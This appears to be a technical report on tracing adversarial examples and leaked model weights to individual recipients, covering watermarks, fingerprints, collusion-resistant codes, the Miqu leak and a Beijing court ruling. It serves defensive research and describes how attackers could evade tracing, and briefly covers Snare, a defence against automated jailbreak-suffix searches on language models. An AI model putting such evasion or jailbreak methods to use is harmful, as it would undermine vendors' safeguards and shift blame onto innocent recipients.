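In the main experiment, Fang and colleagues made five copies, attacked one of them 1,000 times in each setting, and counted how often the rule identified it. They used four attacks that use only the copy's top answer, on small photographs, German traffic signs and a larger set of photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy ranged from 90.2% to 98.0% with $\alpha = 0.15$ and from 70.0% to 97.3% with $\alpha = 0.05$.

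The lowest figure came from SurFree, an attack that uses the shape of the boundary instead of estimating slopes. Fang and colleagues explain that it can therefore miss a trap made of steep slopes, especially when the tracer has little weight. At $\alpha = 0.15$, SurFree was only slightly better than the other attacks at avoiding identification.

The researchers also tried ten copies, and accuracy with ResNet networks stayed at roughly 95% or more. They argue that simulation can estimate the accuracy for any number of copies, because the differences for innocent copies all follow nearly the same distribution. The simulation matched their real results for two to ten copies.

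Going from ten copies to 1,000 is a much bigger step. If each innocent copy had an independent 0.5% chance of outscoring the guilty one, the investigator would be right 98% of the time with five copies, 96% with ten and less than 1% with 1,000. The real figure for 1,000 would probably be much better, because mistakes cluster in attacks that carry only a faint trace, where many innocent copies outscore the guilty one. Other attacks carry a trace so strong that no innocent copy comes close. But the five-copy result barely narrows down how much better the figure would be. To estimate it, a vendor would need to know how often an innocent copy scores extremely high, which takes far more images than a test with five suspects.

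Several pieces of evidence from the same attacker would help trace the attack. In the student project, adding up the scores from several adversarial images improved accuracy in tests with more than one attacker.

### When the culprit isn't on the list

Both methods assume that the investigator holds every candidate copy and that the attacker used one of them. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026), which covers the related problem of identifying which AI model generated an image, calls this the closed-set assumption. An open-set method must also be able to return "unknown" as the source.

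Some copy will always have the lowest masked change or the largest tracer difference, even if the attacker used none of the 1,000. They could have built the sign on a surrogate, another company's classifier, or last year's version of the same model. In that case, an investigator who follows either rule literally will accuse somebody innocent.

The obvious fix is to accuse nobody unless the evidence passes some threshold, and Fang and colleagues' data suggest this might work. They compared the distributions of the tracer differences using a statistic that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Guilty and innocent copies differed by 0.81 to 0.93, while innocent copies differed from each other by less than 0.1. But even at 0.93, the best single threshold could wrongly accuse up to 7% of innocent copies, or about 70 of 1,000. A usable threshold would have to be stricter, which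 would leave more attacks untraced. It would also have to be set using attacks like those the investigator expects, and all of Fang and colleagues' attackers could only query their copies.

### What reading the weights would change

In both designs, the recipient can't open the model file. Fang and colleagues suggest building the model into a chip or offering it as an online service, and their recipients see only the top answer. The attack scripts in Cheng and colleagues' code are also all query attacks, although some use the model's scores. Any conclusions about white-box attackers are therefore mostly inference.

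A careless white-box attacker might be easier to trace than one who can only query the model. The exact gradient is zero for any pixel a copy ignores, so a plain gradient attack on one of Cheng and colleagues' copies would leave those pixels untouched, without the noise that made NES harder to trace. The steep slopes of Fang and colleagues' tracer would also appear in the exact gradient of the complete copy and should steer a gradient attack at least as strongly as a query-only one.

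A white-box attacker who knows about the tracing can evade it much more effectively, because the mask is in the file. In the four-pixel example, the owner of copy 412 could read the mask 1001 and change the first and last pixels by 0.20 as well. Copy 412 would respond exactly as before, because it ignores both pixels. The scores would become 0.20 for copy 412, 0.19 for copy 17 and 0.20 for copy 230, so the investigator would accuse the recipient of copy 17.

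This attacker may not need the file. Someone who sees the class scores could find the mask by changing one input value at a time and noting which changes never affect the scores. For a 32-by-32 colour image, that takes about 3,000 queries, while one attack in Cheng and colleagues' code may use up to 10,000 on a single image. If this method works, the mask fails Carlini and colleagues' condition that nobody should be able to extract a defender's secret through queries. The student project didn't test it.

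The loss term could also mislead the investigator. It treats copies that are only slightly wrong as the likely source, which suits attacks that stop at the first success. But a white-box attacker can easily keep going until their own copy is confidently wrong. That copy may then have the highest loss of all, and the version of the method that works without the original image would be the most likely to fail because it relies heavily on the loss.

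Fang and colleagues' tracer has the same weakness as the attractors, because a recipient who can open the file can delete it and attack the shared classifier. The tracer can change the gap between two classes by at most $2\alpha$, so

$$M_i(x)[a] - M_i(x)[c] \;\geq\; C(x)[a] - C(x)[c] - 2\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.15$, any sign that makes the shared classifier score "no entry" more than 0.30 above every other class will fool all 1,000 copies. The search for such a sign used no tracer, so the sign should not reveal which copy it came from. The recipient with the largest tracer difference would then be more or less random.

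No white-box experiment confirms this, but two of Fang and colleagues' results support it. With random tracers, accuracy was close to guessing, which shows that the rule can do little if the attack isn't drawn to the tracer. Accuracy also fell from 98% to 50% when an attacker used two copies at once, which the researchers attribute to the attack concentrating on the shared classifier.

Experiments on related problems show how much the result depends on what the attacker can read. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (November 2026) tests whether an auditor can still recognise images from a particular generator after an attacker has altered them to avoid recognition. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attacker couldn't read the auditor's settings, the score fell from almost 1 to about 0.95 at worst. An attacker with full knowledge reduced it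 to 0.31 with a change of one brightness step out of 255 per pixel, which made the test worse than guessing because it now tended to favour the wrong answer.

An informed attacker can also shift the blame to another model. *Lightweight Detection and Model Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Residual Statistical Fingerprints* (2024) identifies which model generated a voice recording from the statistical traces the model leaves. It then tests this method against an attacker who knows every model's trace. The strongest gradient attack got recordings attributed to an innocent model of the attacker's choice almost every time.

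In the image study, the auditor can keep the decisive settings private because the generator doesn't depend on them. A vendor who wants to trace adversarial examples can't keep the whole secret private. An attack carries a trace only if the copy it was built on behaves differently from other copies, so at least part of the secret has to be in the recipient's file.

### Evidence from stolen server models

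*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) did test white-box attackers on a closely related problem. In its scenario, hackers steal an image classifier from a company's server. The company replaces the classifier with a new version and wants to recognise adversarial examples that the hackers built on the old one.

Neo trains each version on the original data plus a different set of artificial images, which shifts the model's decision boundaries slightly. A filter then compares each input's loss on the stolen version with its loss on the new one, because an attack tuned on the stolen version fits that version unusually well. The attackers in the experiments had the weights of every stolen version, the filters that had protected those versions and a tenth of the training data, but could only query the current version.

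Neo withstood 7 to 10 successive thefts before attacks started succeeding at a substantial rate. Seven attacks that the researchers designed specifically to defeat Neo typically reduced the number of thefts it could survive by less than one. This is the best evidence that white-box attacks can carry a recognisable trace of the model they were built on, even when the attacker tries to hide it.

Neo only decides whether to reject an input, which is easier than picking one recipient out of 1,000. It also relies on a comparison model that the attacker hasn't read. A vendor who distributes different copies has many such models, since the owner of copy 412 can't normally read the other 999. An investigator could look for the copy that an attack fits unusually well compared with the rest. It is an open question whether this would work among so many similar copies. The vendor would also have to spread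 the differences through the weights, as VeilNN does.

### Does limiting transfer make tracing easier?

If a sign fools only copy 412, an investigator can easily trace it by running it through all the copies and seeing which one misreads it. But such a sign doesn't endanger anyone else's car, so there may be little to investigate. A vendor mostly needs to trace attacks that also fool other people's copies.

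Fang and colleagues report these cases separately for two attacks on small photographs, HopSkipJump and QEBA, both of which estimate slopes through queries. Each row covers 1,000 images that fooled the attacker's copy, in the test with five copies:

| Attack | $\alpha$ | Also fooled another copy | Of these, traced | Of these, not traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.05 | 686 | 638 (93%) | 48 |
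| HopSkipJump | 0.10 | 254 | 229 (90%) | 25 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.15 | 108 | 81 (75%) | 27 |
| QEBA | 0.05 | 308 | 252 (82%) | 56 |
| QEBA | 0.10 | 318 | 289 (91%) | 29 |
| QEBA | 0.15 | 342 | 322 (94%) | 20 |

The investigator traced every image that fooled only the attacker's copy. All the mistakes involved images that also fooled other copies, and so could harm somebody else, which makes the overall accuracy misleading. For HopSkipJump at $\alpha = 0.15$, overall accuracy was 97.3%, but the investigator failed to trace one in four of the images that transferred.

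Giving the tracer more weight made HopSkipJump attacks transfer much less often, but the ones that still transferred were harder to trace, presumably because they relied more on the shared classifier. The vendor was still better off, because the number of images that both fooled another copy and escaped tracing fell from 48 to 27. With QEBA, more weight made tracing more accurate without reducing transfer at all, and that number fell from 56 to 20. Since the relationship between transfer and tracing differed between the two attacks, a vendor comparing designs should count the images that both fool another copy and escape tracing.

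This also makes the two methods hard to compare. Cheng and colleagues' code keeps only images that fool at least one copy besides the attacker's, which excludes all the easy cases, while Fang and colleagues' headline figures include them. An accuracy of 92% without the easy cases could be a better result than 97% with them.

### Work since 2023

Few researchers have studied how to trace an attack to one copy. The 2024 student project is the most direct continuation, and it mainly aimed to identify several attackers working together. The published experiments still use digital images and at most about a hundred copies, so they don't cover a case like a weathered sign and 1,000 cars.

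*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) records how information flows through a network as it processes an input, and uses the record to detect adversarial examples in images and malware. A vendor could use such a detector to notice an attack, but would still need another method to find its source.

*Snare* (2026) also uses a trap, but for language models. It concerns jailbreaks in which the attacker runs an automated search for a suffix, a string of text to add to a harmful question. The defender fine-tunes the model in advance so that the search tends to end with a suffix that either fails or remains traceable. The set-up has only one defended model, so to identify a recipient, a vendor would need many versions of it whose traps lead to recognisably different suffixes.

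A recipient who can read the weights might also get around this. Snare adds its trap with the kind of small add-on Tan and colleagues used for their largest models, and a recipient who gets it as a separate file could leave it out. If the vendor started from an openly released parent model, the attacker could avoid the trap by searching for the suffix on the parent, since prompts built on a parent often work on its descendants.

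## Tracing leaked weights to the recipient

In January 2024, a language model called Miqu-70b appeared online and scored well enough on tests that people began to speculate about its origin. On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model (Dataconomy, 2024). The file was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to save space, and Mensch said it was watermarked.

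Mensch claimed that the model was Mistral's and that it had leaked through a particular customer. Mistral could have identified the customer from the file only if each customer's copy carried a different mark. Mensch didn't say whether the copies were marked this way or how the company identified the employee, who may have confessed.

### Three claims about a leaked file

A vendor with a suspicious file may want to show that the model is its own, that the model descends from its own, or that the file is the copy it sent to a particular recipient. Each claim needs different evidence. Suppose the traffic-sign vendor built its classifier from an openly released parent model, put an ownership watermark in all 1,000 copies, and added a different recipient fingerprint to each. Its tests should give these results:

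| Test | Copy 412 | Copy 17 | Another company's model from the same parent | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership watermark | Match | Match | No match | No match |
| Natural fingerprint | Match | Match | Probably a match | No match |
| Fingerprint of recipient 412 | Match | No match | No match | No match |

Only the recipient fingerprint distinguishes copy 412 from copy 17, so the vendor can't identify the leaker without it.

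A natural fingerprint also works for a model stolen before the vendor marked it, but it can't always show whose model was copied. The Decoder reported that Mistral had trained Miqu from Meta's Llama 2, so a test of descent would have linked the leaked file to Llama 2 and to the many other models built on it.

The vendor can fingerprint recipients' copies with much the same techniques it uses for ownership watermarks. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* suggests that several ownership schemes could identify recipients if the vendor embedded a different signature, logo or serial number in each copy.

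### Reading a mark from the weights

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a way to hide a string of bits in a model's weights. The defender takes the weights $w$ of one layer, multiplies them by a secret table of numbers $X$, and checks whether each result is positive:

$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_j X_{ij}\, w_j > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

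Each row of $X$ is a secret direction, and bit $b_i$ records whether the weights point along direction $i$ or against it.

Take a layer with only four weights, 0.40, −0.30, 0.28 and 0.10, and three secret directions. The vendor wants copy 412 to carry the code 101, so it trains that copy a little further until its weights are 0.42, −0.31, 0.18 and 0.26:

| Secret direction | Original weights | Bit | Copy 412 | Bit |
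|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 1.17 | 1 |
| −1, 1, 1, −1 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, 1 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |

If the leaker rounds the weights to one decimal place, the three results become 1.2, −0.8 and 0.2, and the code is still 101. A real layer has thousands of weights or more, so each has to change much less, and rounding errors tend to cancel. Someone without $X$ doesn't know which combinations of weights carry the code.

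A vendor with 1,000 recipients needs a code much longer than ten bits. Ten bits allow 1,024 codes, just enough to give each recipient a different one, but nearly every unmarked model would then appear to carry some recipient's code.

Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, adapted this approach to identify recipients. The vendor gives recipient $j$ a list of numbers, $f_j$, and fine-tunes that recipient's copy to minimise

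$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \gamma\, \mathrm{MSE}(f_j - Xw),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ measures the model's errors on its normal task, MSE is the average squared difference between $f_j$ and $Xw$, and $\gamma$ sets how hard training pulls the weights towards the code. To read the mark, the vendor computes $Xw$ from the suspect file and looks for the recipient whose list fits it best. This requires $X$ and the codes, but not the original model. Before computing $Xw$, the vendor also averages the weights over the layer's output channels, so a leaker can't hide the code by putting those channels in a different order.

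In the simpler version of DeepMarks, the lists are at right angles to one another, which makes them easy to tell apart, but 1,000 recipients need lists of 1,000 numbers. Another version uses overlapping codes. By Chen and colleagues' formula, lists of 112 numbers could cover 1,036 recipients. The overlaps also help against recipients who average their copies together. The team reports that the marks survived fine-tuning and pruning in tests on small image classifiers.

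Hiding the code is harder than hiding $X$. The extra training can change the overall spread of the weights in the marked layer. Wang and Kerschbaum showed earlier that this change revealed the 2017 watermark and that an attacker could overwrite it. Their *RIGA* (2021) therefore trains a second network to tell marked weights from unmarked ones, and trains the model to make its weights hard for that network to identify as marked. It also replaces the multiplication by $X$ with a small neural network that reads the message.

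Marks of this kind need not change the model's answers. Wang and Kerschbaum consider this important for uses such as cancer diagnosis, but they point out that it also makes the marks useless against distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. If the recipient of copy 412 distilled it and posted only the new model, the new model's weights would contain no trace of the code.

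### Reading a mark from the answers

A defender who can't get the file can look for a mark in the model's behaviour instead. The vendor trains the model to answer secret queries in an unusual way, and later sends those queries to the suspect model.

*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. It shrinks pictures from four classes, combines them into one image, and trains the model to give such images a label that an ordinary model would almost never choose. In a test on small pictures of clothing, the marked model gave the combined images that label every time, an unmarked model never did, and accuracy on normal pictures fell from 91.55% to 91.49%. The method is an ownership watermark, designed to survive when someone copies the model by querying it.

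For a language model, a secret query can be the beginning of an ordinary sentence. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". The obvious next word is "in", but the vendor could train copy 412, and not copy 17, to continue with "as", which can begin a sensible ending about enzymes. If a suspect service continues with "as", this is weak evidence that it runs copy 412, because another model might choose the same word. The evidence is strong if the service also gives most of copy 412's several hundred other secret answers and few of those that the vendor taught only to other copies.

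### Thousands of marks in one language model

Nasery and colleagues call the secret beginning a key and the trained continuation a response. They wanted to fit as many key-response pairs as possible into a model, because a vendor with many recipients needs many pairs, and a recipient can block any key that becomes public.

Training the model to give unusual answers damages it. If the vendor trains it to continue the sentence about proteins with a random word such as "coffee", the training works against much of what the model has learned about English. An obvious answer would do no damage, but every other model would give it too.

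They solve this by choosing an answer that is sensible but uncommon. Suppose the original model gives "in" a probability of 0.72, "for" 0.06 and "throughout" 0.05, followed by "as", "within" and "by" with lower probabilities. The method goes down the list, adding up the probabilities until the total reaches at least 0.8, which here takes three words, and then picks at random from the next three. In practice, the original models gave the chosen answers an average probability of only 0.014.

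Two further measures limit the damage. After each training step, the vendor mixes the new weights with the original ones, using 25% of the new and 75% of the original. It also includes ordinary text from the original model in the training data. With 1,024 marks in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the choice of answers and these two measures had the following effects:

| Secret answers | Measures to limit damage | Average score on six benchmarks | Marks that survived fine-tuning |
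|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Sensible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

All the measures improved quality, but only choosing better answers also helped the marks survive. The others made the marks easier to lose because they keep the model close to an unmarked one.

The team fitted 24,576 marks into the same model without a significant loss of quality, whereas marks that paired ordinary English keys with random answers caused a clear loss beyond 256. However, benchmark scores fell by about 5% of their original value on models from the Mistral and Gemma families and on the chat version of Llama, and a vendor competing on those scores might well object.

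#### Assigning marks to copies

To tell the copies apart, the vendor makes a list of $M$ keys and puts each key in each copy independently with probability $p$. It can therefore release copies one at a time without deciding the total in advance. When the vendor finds a suspect model, it queries the model with all $M$ keys. Each time the model gives the secret answer to a key, every copy with that key gets a point. The vendor names the copy with the most points as the source.

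With six keys and three copies, the result might look like this:

| Key | Copy 412 | Copy 17 | Copy 230 | Suspect gives the secret answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has it | Has it | – | Yes |
| B | – | Has it | – | No |
| C | Has it | – | Has it | Yes |
| D | – | – | Has it | No |
| E | – | Has it | Has it | No |
| F | Has it | – | – | Yes |
| **Points** | **3** | **1** | **1** | |

If the leaker's training had erased mark F, copy 412 would still have the highest score, with two points to the runner-up's one. Letting copies share marks makes it harder for several recipients to find the marks by comparing their copies.

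On average, the leaked copy gets $Mp$ points and an innocent one gets $Mp^2$. One of the team's experiments used $p = 0.243$ and up to several thousand keys for 2,048 copies. With 2,048 keys, the leaked copy would have about 498 marks, and an innocent copy would share about 121 of them on average. If a share $s$ of the marks survives, the scores fall to $sMp$ and $sMp^2$. At 60% survival, they would be about 299 and 73, and at 10%, about 50 and 12. At 10%, the innocent copy's score would typically vary by only about three points either way, so the vendor could usually still pick out the right copy.

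This calculation assumes that marks disappear at random. That is plausible for ordinary fine-tuning, since Nasery and colleagues found little difference beforehand between the marks a model later forgot and those it kept. However, they tested whether marks survive separately from whether copies can be identified, and they left to later work attacks that combine fine-tuning with pooling several copies.

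#### What survives further training

The main survival test was to fine-tune the marked model for two passes through Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and answers. When the model started with 8,192 marks, more than 60% survived, or roughly 4,900. That is a smaller share than the 77% that survived when it started with 1,024, but far more than the roughly 790 marks left in that case. A model with only 1 billion weights kept close to half of its 8,192 marks.

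Training on more examples erased more marks, but the subject of the examples mattered too. A set of mathematics problems four times the size of Alpaca erased fewer marks than Alpaca did, probably because mathematics problems are less similar to the keys.

The researchers also merged a marked model with Llama's unmarked chat version by averaging their weights. In an equal mixture, 61% of the 1,024 marks survived. About 10% survived when the marked model contributed only a fifth, though that mixture was mostly the chat model.

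All these figures are for a recipient who alters the model without trying to remove the marks. Nasery and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the keys or what kind of sentences they are. A defender can reasonably keep the individual keys secret, but anyone can learn the kind of sentence from the published paper. Under the rule Carlini and colleagues recommend, a proper test would give the attacker everything except the keys. The results support using these marks to trace a recipient who fine-tunes a leaked model for ordinary reasons, but they are much weaker evidence that the marks would work against one who has read the paper.

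### Descent after the model has changed

A vendor may still be able to show where a model came from even if it never added marks or further training has destroyed them. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how two language models react to a one-word change.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, components called attention heads determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. AttnDiff records these attention patterns for two nearly identical sentences, such as one saying that parallel lines never intersect and one saying that they always do. It then subtracts one pattern from the other to isolate the change caused by the swapped word. It summarises this change with three numbers per head, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 3,072 numbers for each pair of sentences.

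The investigator repeats this for 60 pairs, covering subjects from medicine to computer code. For each model, they then make a 60-by-60 table of how similar its reactions to the different pairs are, and adjust it to remove overall averages. If $K$ is the adjusted table for the vendor's model and $K'$ the one for the suspect, the score is

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KK')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K'^2)}},$$

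where $\mathrm{tr}(KK')$ multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. A score of 1 means that the tables have the same pattern. Both tables are the same size whatever the models' architectures, so the investigator can compare a model with one that has lost half its layers.

The table below gives AttnDiff's scores for altered models alongside those of PCS, an older method that compares the weights directly. Each score is for a suspect model and a model it actually descends from.

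| Alteration | Comparisons | AttnDiff | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5 million to 700 billion tokens | 6 | 0.986–0.999 | 0.505–0.999 |
| Removing whole parts of the network | 6 | 0.988–0.995 | 0 |
| Removing individual weights | 3 | 0.993–1.000 | 0.956–0.962 |
| Merging the weights of similar models | 3 | 0.956–1.000 | 0.999 |
| Combining the behaviour of dissimilar models | 3 | 0.785–0.996 | 0–1.000 |

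Comparing weights directly works well unless someone changes the architecture or continues training the model for a very long time. AttnDiff is much more reliable in those cases. It is weakest when a model has learned the behaviour of other models with different architectures, which is also when it is hardest to define what it means for one model to descend from another.

High scores for related models are useful only if unrelated models score low. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 models descended from Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated ones. A randomly chosen descendant scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model 98.8% of the time. However, REEF, an earlier method that compares internal activations, did almost as well at 98.7%.

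The choice of threshold matters more than that small difference. At a threshold of 0.25, AttnDiff identified all 36 descendants but, judging by the reported precision, also flagged 8 of the 33 unrelated models. At 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 descendants. The paper's headline figures, above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones, therefore don't hold for the whole collection. A vendor about to accuse someone should use the higher threshold, even though it will miss some copies.

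The team also tested an attacker who knew the method, had some of the sentence pairs, and trained the suspect model to react less to them. With 12 of the 60 pairs, this lowered the score on those pairs from 0.992 to 0.738. The score on a fresh set of pairs stayed at about 0.99, so a vendor can defend against this attack by keeping some pairs secret. The test covered one pair of models and a short training run, and the researchers don't claim it settles what a determined attacker could do.

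AttnDiff can't identify the leaker. One model fine-tuned on 5 million tokens still scored 0.999 against its parent, and two copies that differ only in their marks would probably be even more alike. An investigator might use AttnDiff to establish that a heavily altered model came from the vendor, and then look for whatever remains of the recipient's mark.

AttnDiff also needs access to the suspect model's internal workings. For image classifiers, Lukas and colleagues developed a test that needs only queries to tell whether a suspect model was derived from the vendor's. They train 18 imitations of the vendor's model and 18 independent models, then search for altered images that the original and its imitations misclassify in the same way but the independent models don't. They score each image by multiplying the share of imitations it fools by the share of independent models it doesn't fool,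 and keep only images that score at least 0.95. The test separated retrained imitations from independent models perfectly, though some attacks designed to defeat it succeeded.

### When the defender can read the suspect's weights

Projecting the weights or recording attention patterns requires white-box access to the suspect model. Zhang and colleagues assume the defender has this access and describe the assumption as consistent with legal and auditing procedures. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on where the suspect model is.

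The assumption that the vendor can obtain the leaked weights is safest when someone has posted them openly, as with Miqu. The vendor can then download the file and run any test, including the secret queries, without anybody filtering the questions or changing the answers. It may first have to convert the file to a usable format, as Zhou and colleagues did with phone models.

A seized device may also contain the file, but the investigator may not be able to read it. If the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, the investigator faces the same obstacles as any attacker with physical access to the device.

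A host that rents out computers might agree to test a customer's model without handing over the file. AttnDiff suits this arrangement because it needs no gradients and only 120 runs of the model, which take about five minutes on one graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights. The host could run the test and return the attention patterns, but the vendor would have to trust that the host had tested the right model.

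#### Court-ordered inspection and the Beijing ruling

A court can also have experts compare the models, as a Chinese case shows. In June 2020, the video app Douyin released an effect that turned users' faces into cartoon characters in real time. That August, the company Yiruike added a similar effect to its app B612. Douyin sued, and National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that Douyin won on appeal on 31 March 2025.

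*科技法治典型案例集* (Typical Cases on Technology and the Rule of Law), a casebook from the Beijing Communist Party committee's office for law-based governance, describes the evidence. Technical experts first compared the pictures that the two effects produced and found the same overall style, details and flaws. They then compared the models and found that the structure, the numbers in the convolutional layers (the parts that detect patterns in an image), the resolution and the activation functions matched closely.

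Yiruike said another company had developed Yiruike's model independently, but it produced no adequate records of the development, training data or tuning. The court concluded that Yiruike had used Douyin's model, citing the close match, Yiruike's possible access to Douyin's effect, and the missing records. Yiruike had to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 in costs. Douyin had asked for more than 5 million.

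According to the casebook, this was the first final judgment in China to protect an AI model's structure and parameters. The court based that protection on unfair-competition law, not copyright.

Douyin relied on what this report calls a natural fingerprint, and neither account mentions a planted watermark. The matching layer data was probably the strongest technical evidence, because two teams could choose the same architecture from published research but would be very unlikely to arrive at the same weights by training separately. Shared flaws are similarly useful because nobody designs them on purpose. The case established copying by a competitor, so the court did not need to identify a leaker among many recipients.

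The missing records also mattered legally in a way that a similarity score alone would not have, because a company that trained its own model can normally produce logs, data and earlier versions. According to the casebook, however, courts should accept similarities that result from public research or legitimate improvement.

#### Reasons not to assume access

Most suspect models are harder to access. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, consider a company that offers somebody else's model as its own through an online service. They note that investigators can rarely obtain the suspect model in such cases, which limits the use of marks in the weights. Yang and colleagues also say that access to a model's internals is often impractical.

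Even an innocent company has reason to refuse an inspection, because its weights may be its most valuable trade secret and the accuser is often a competitor. A vendor could make an accusation just to see inside a rival's model, and a court that ordered inspection whenever someone asked would encourage this.

A neutral expert who examines both models can reduce that risk, but the expert needs the suspect's weights and the vendor's secrets, such as the table $X$ or the list of keys. Hu and colleagues designed VeriDIP to work through queries partly to avoid such sharing.

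A court will probably want some evidence before it orders a company to open its model, and the vendor has to get that evidence without access to the weights. In the Beijing case, anyone could see that the two apps' cartoons looked alike. For two chatbots, the equivalent might be matching answers to secret queries. A vendor that expects to go to court would therefore benefit from using both kinds of mark, one that it can read through queries to justify an inspection and another in the weights for the inspection itself.

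### When the suspect filters the questions

A recipient who sells access to copy 412 from a private server can block questions that look like tests. Keys made of random words are easy to recognise, so Nasery and colleagues use ordinary English sentences. They do this even though random strings damage the model less and survive fine-tuning better than ordinary sentences paired with random answers.

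A service can also disrupt the test without meaning to. Many hosts put their own instructions in front of every question, and in one test this reduced the detectable share of 1,024 marks from 99.2% to 55.1%. Including such instructions when training the marks brought the share back up to 98.5%. Services also add randomness to their answers, so the secret answer may not appear every time. The vendor can ask repeatedly, or train the model to give several secret answers to each key.

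Keys that become public are a more lasting problem because every other recipient can then block them. Identifying a recipient uses up many keys at once, since the published method sends the whole list.

The large capacity lets the vendor use fresh keys for each investigation. If each copy holds 24,576 marks and each key has a 24.3% chance of being in any one copy, the vendor can use a list of about 101,000 keys. At 2,048 keys per investigation, that would be enough for 49 investigations. This figure is optimistic because a smaller share of marks survives fine-tuning when a model holds more of them, but a vendor is unlikely to need that many.

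If a host blocks the vendor completely, the vendor can examine only the text or images that the service's customers have published. Zhao and colleagues call this no-box verification and note that it works only for models whose output means something by itself, such as text. Many no-box schemes hide a signal in the way the software chooses each word. They suit a vendor that runs the model itself, but a recipient who has the weights can avoid the signal by running them with software that chooses words normally.

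Filtering also degrades the host's service. The vendor can send its keys from ordinary customer accounts over several weeks, mixed with normal questions. To block them, the host would have to refuse or alter its answers to many innocent sentences about proteins, and paying customers would notice.

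## Pooled copies and false accusations

Suppose the vendor finds its classifier online and compares the mark in the file with the fingerprints of all 1,000 recipients. If each innocent recipient has an independent 0.1% chance of matching by accident, the vendor should expect about one innocent match. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The leaker will probably match too, so a typical search would produce two names, one guilty and one innocent. A vendor could truthfully tell a court that the test clears 99.9% of innocent people, but the court might wrongly conclude that the accused was 99.9% certain to be guilty.

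### Why the threshold depends on the number of recipients

A 0.1% false-match rate might be acceptable if the vendor already suspected recipient 412 for other reasons and tested nobody else. If the vendor tests all 1,000 customers, that rate produces about one false match on average. To keep the probability of any false match below $\varepsilon$ among $N$ recipients, the vendor needs a false-match rate of about $\varepsilon/N$ per recipient. For a 1% overall risk, the rate must be about 1 in 100,000 with 1,000 recipients and 1 in 100 million with a million recipients.

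A vendor can make false matches rarer by raising the number of bits that must match. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* gives each copy of an image generator a random 48-bit fingerprint, which a decoder reads from any image the copy generates. An innocent recipient's fingerprint matches the one in the image on about 24 bits by chance. Requiring 35 matching bits gives a false-match rate of about 0.1%. Requiring 41 lowers it to about 3 in 10 million, so the chance of any false match among 1,000 recipients is 0.03%.

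The researchers set the threshold at 41, and images from unaltered copies still passed every time. They could also pick out the right copy from 10,000 with almost no errors. A strict threshold therefore has little downside for the vendor until somebody tampers with the mark.

More evidence also helps. For the secret questions and answers described earlier, Nasery and colleagues prove that an unrelated model gives more than $m$ of $M$ secret answers with probability at most

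$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of candidates from which the vendor randomly picked each answer. With $k=3$, the limit is 24% for more than 6 matches out of 10, but less than one in a million for more than 60 out of 100. The proportion is the same, but luck is much less likely to last for 100 questions.

### What colluders can change

Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the files differ, and those differences may include the marks. They learn nothing about marks that both copies share. Boneh and Shaw's *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998) formalizes this as the marking assumption, under which colluders can change a mark only at positions where their copies differ.

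A small code shows how the shared positions can identify them. Suppose copies 412, 17, 230 and 655 carry 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. The AND of two codes has a 1 only where both have a 1:

| Colluders | AND of their codes |
|---|---|
| 412 and 17 | 0011 |
| 412 and 230 | 0101 |
| 412 and 655 | 0110 |
| 17 and 230 | 1001 |
| 17 and 655 | 1010 |
| 230 and 655 | 1100 |

Each pair of codes has a different AND, and none of these ANDs is the code of a single recipient. If pooling two copies leaves the AND of their codes in the evidence, an investigator who reads 0011 can name both 412 and 17.

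Giving each recipient a different code isn't enough to identify everyone who colluded. Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea in their student project with 1001, 1011 and 0111, but the AND of the first two is 1001, which is the first recipient's own code. The second recipient could therefore collude with the first without being detected.

The four-recipient code also has a weakness if colluders can choose what to put where their copies differ. Recipients 412 and 17 could produce 1111 by putting a 1 in each of the first two positions. Recipients 412 and 230 could also produce 1111, as could 17 and 230. No recipient belongs to all three pairs, so the investigator can't safely accuse anybody.

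Boneh and Shaw showed that a longer code can't remove this problem completely. Given any three recipients' codes, a new code can use, at each position, the symbol that at least two of them share. Any two of the three recipients could have produced this code, because at each position at least one of the two has the chosen symbol. The vendor therefore has to accept some chance of error and make it small.

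### Random codes and their length

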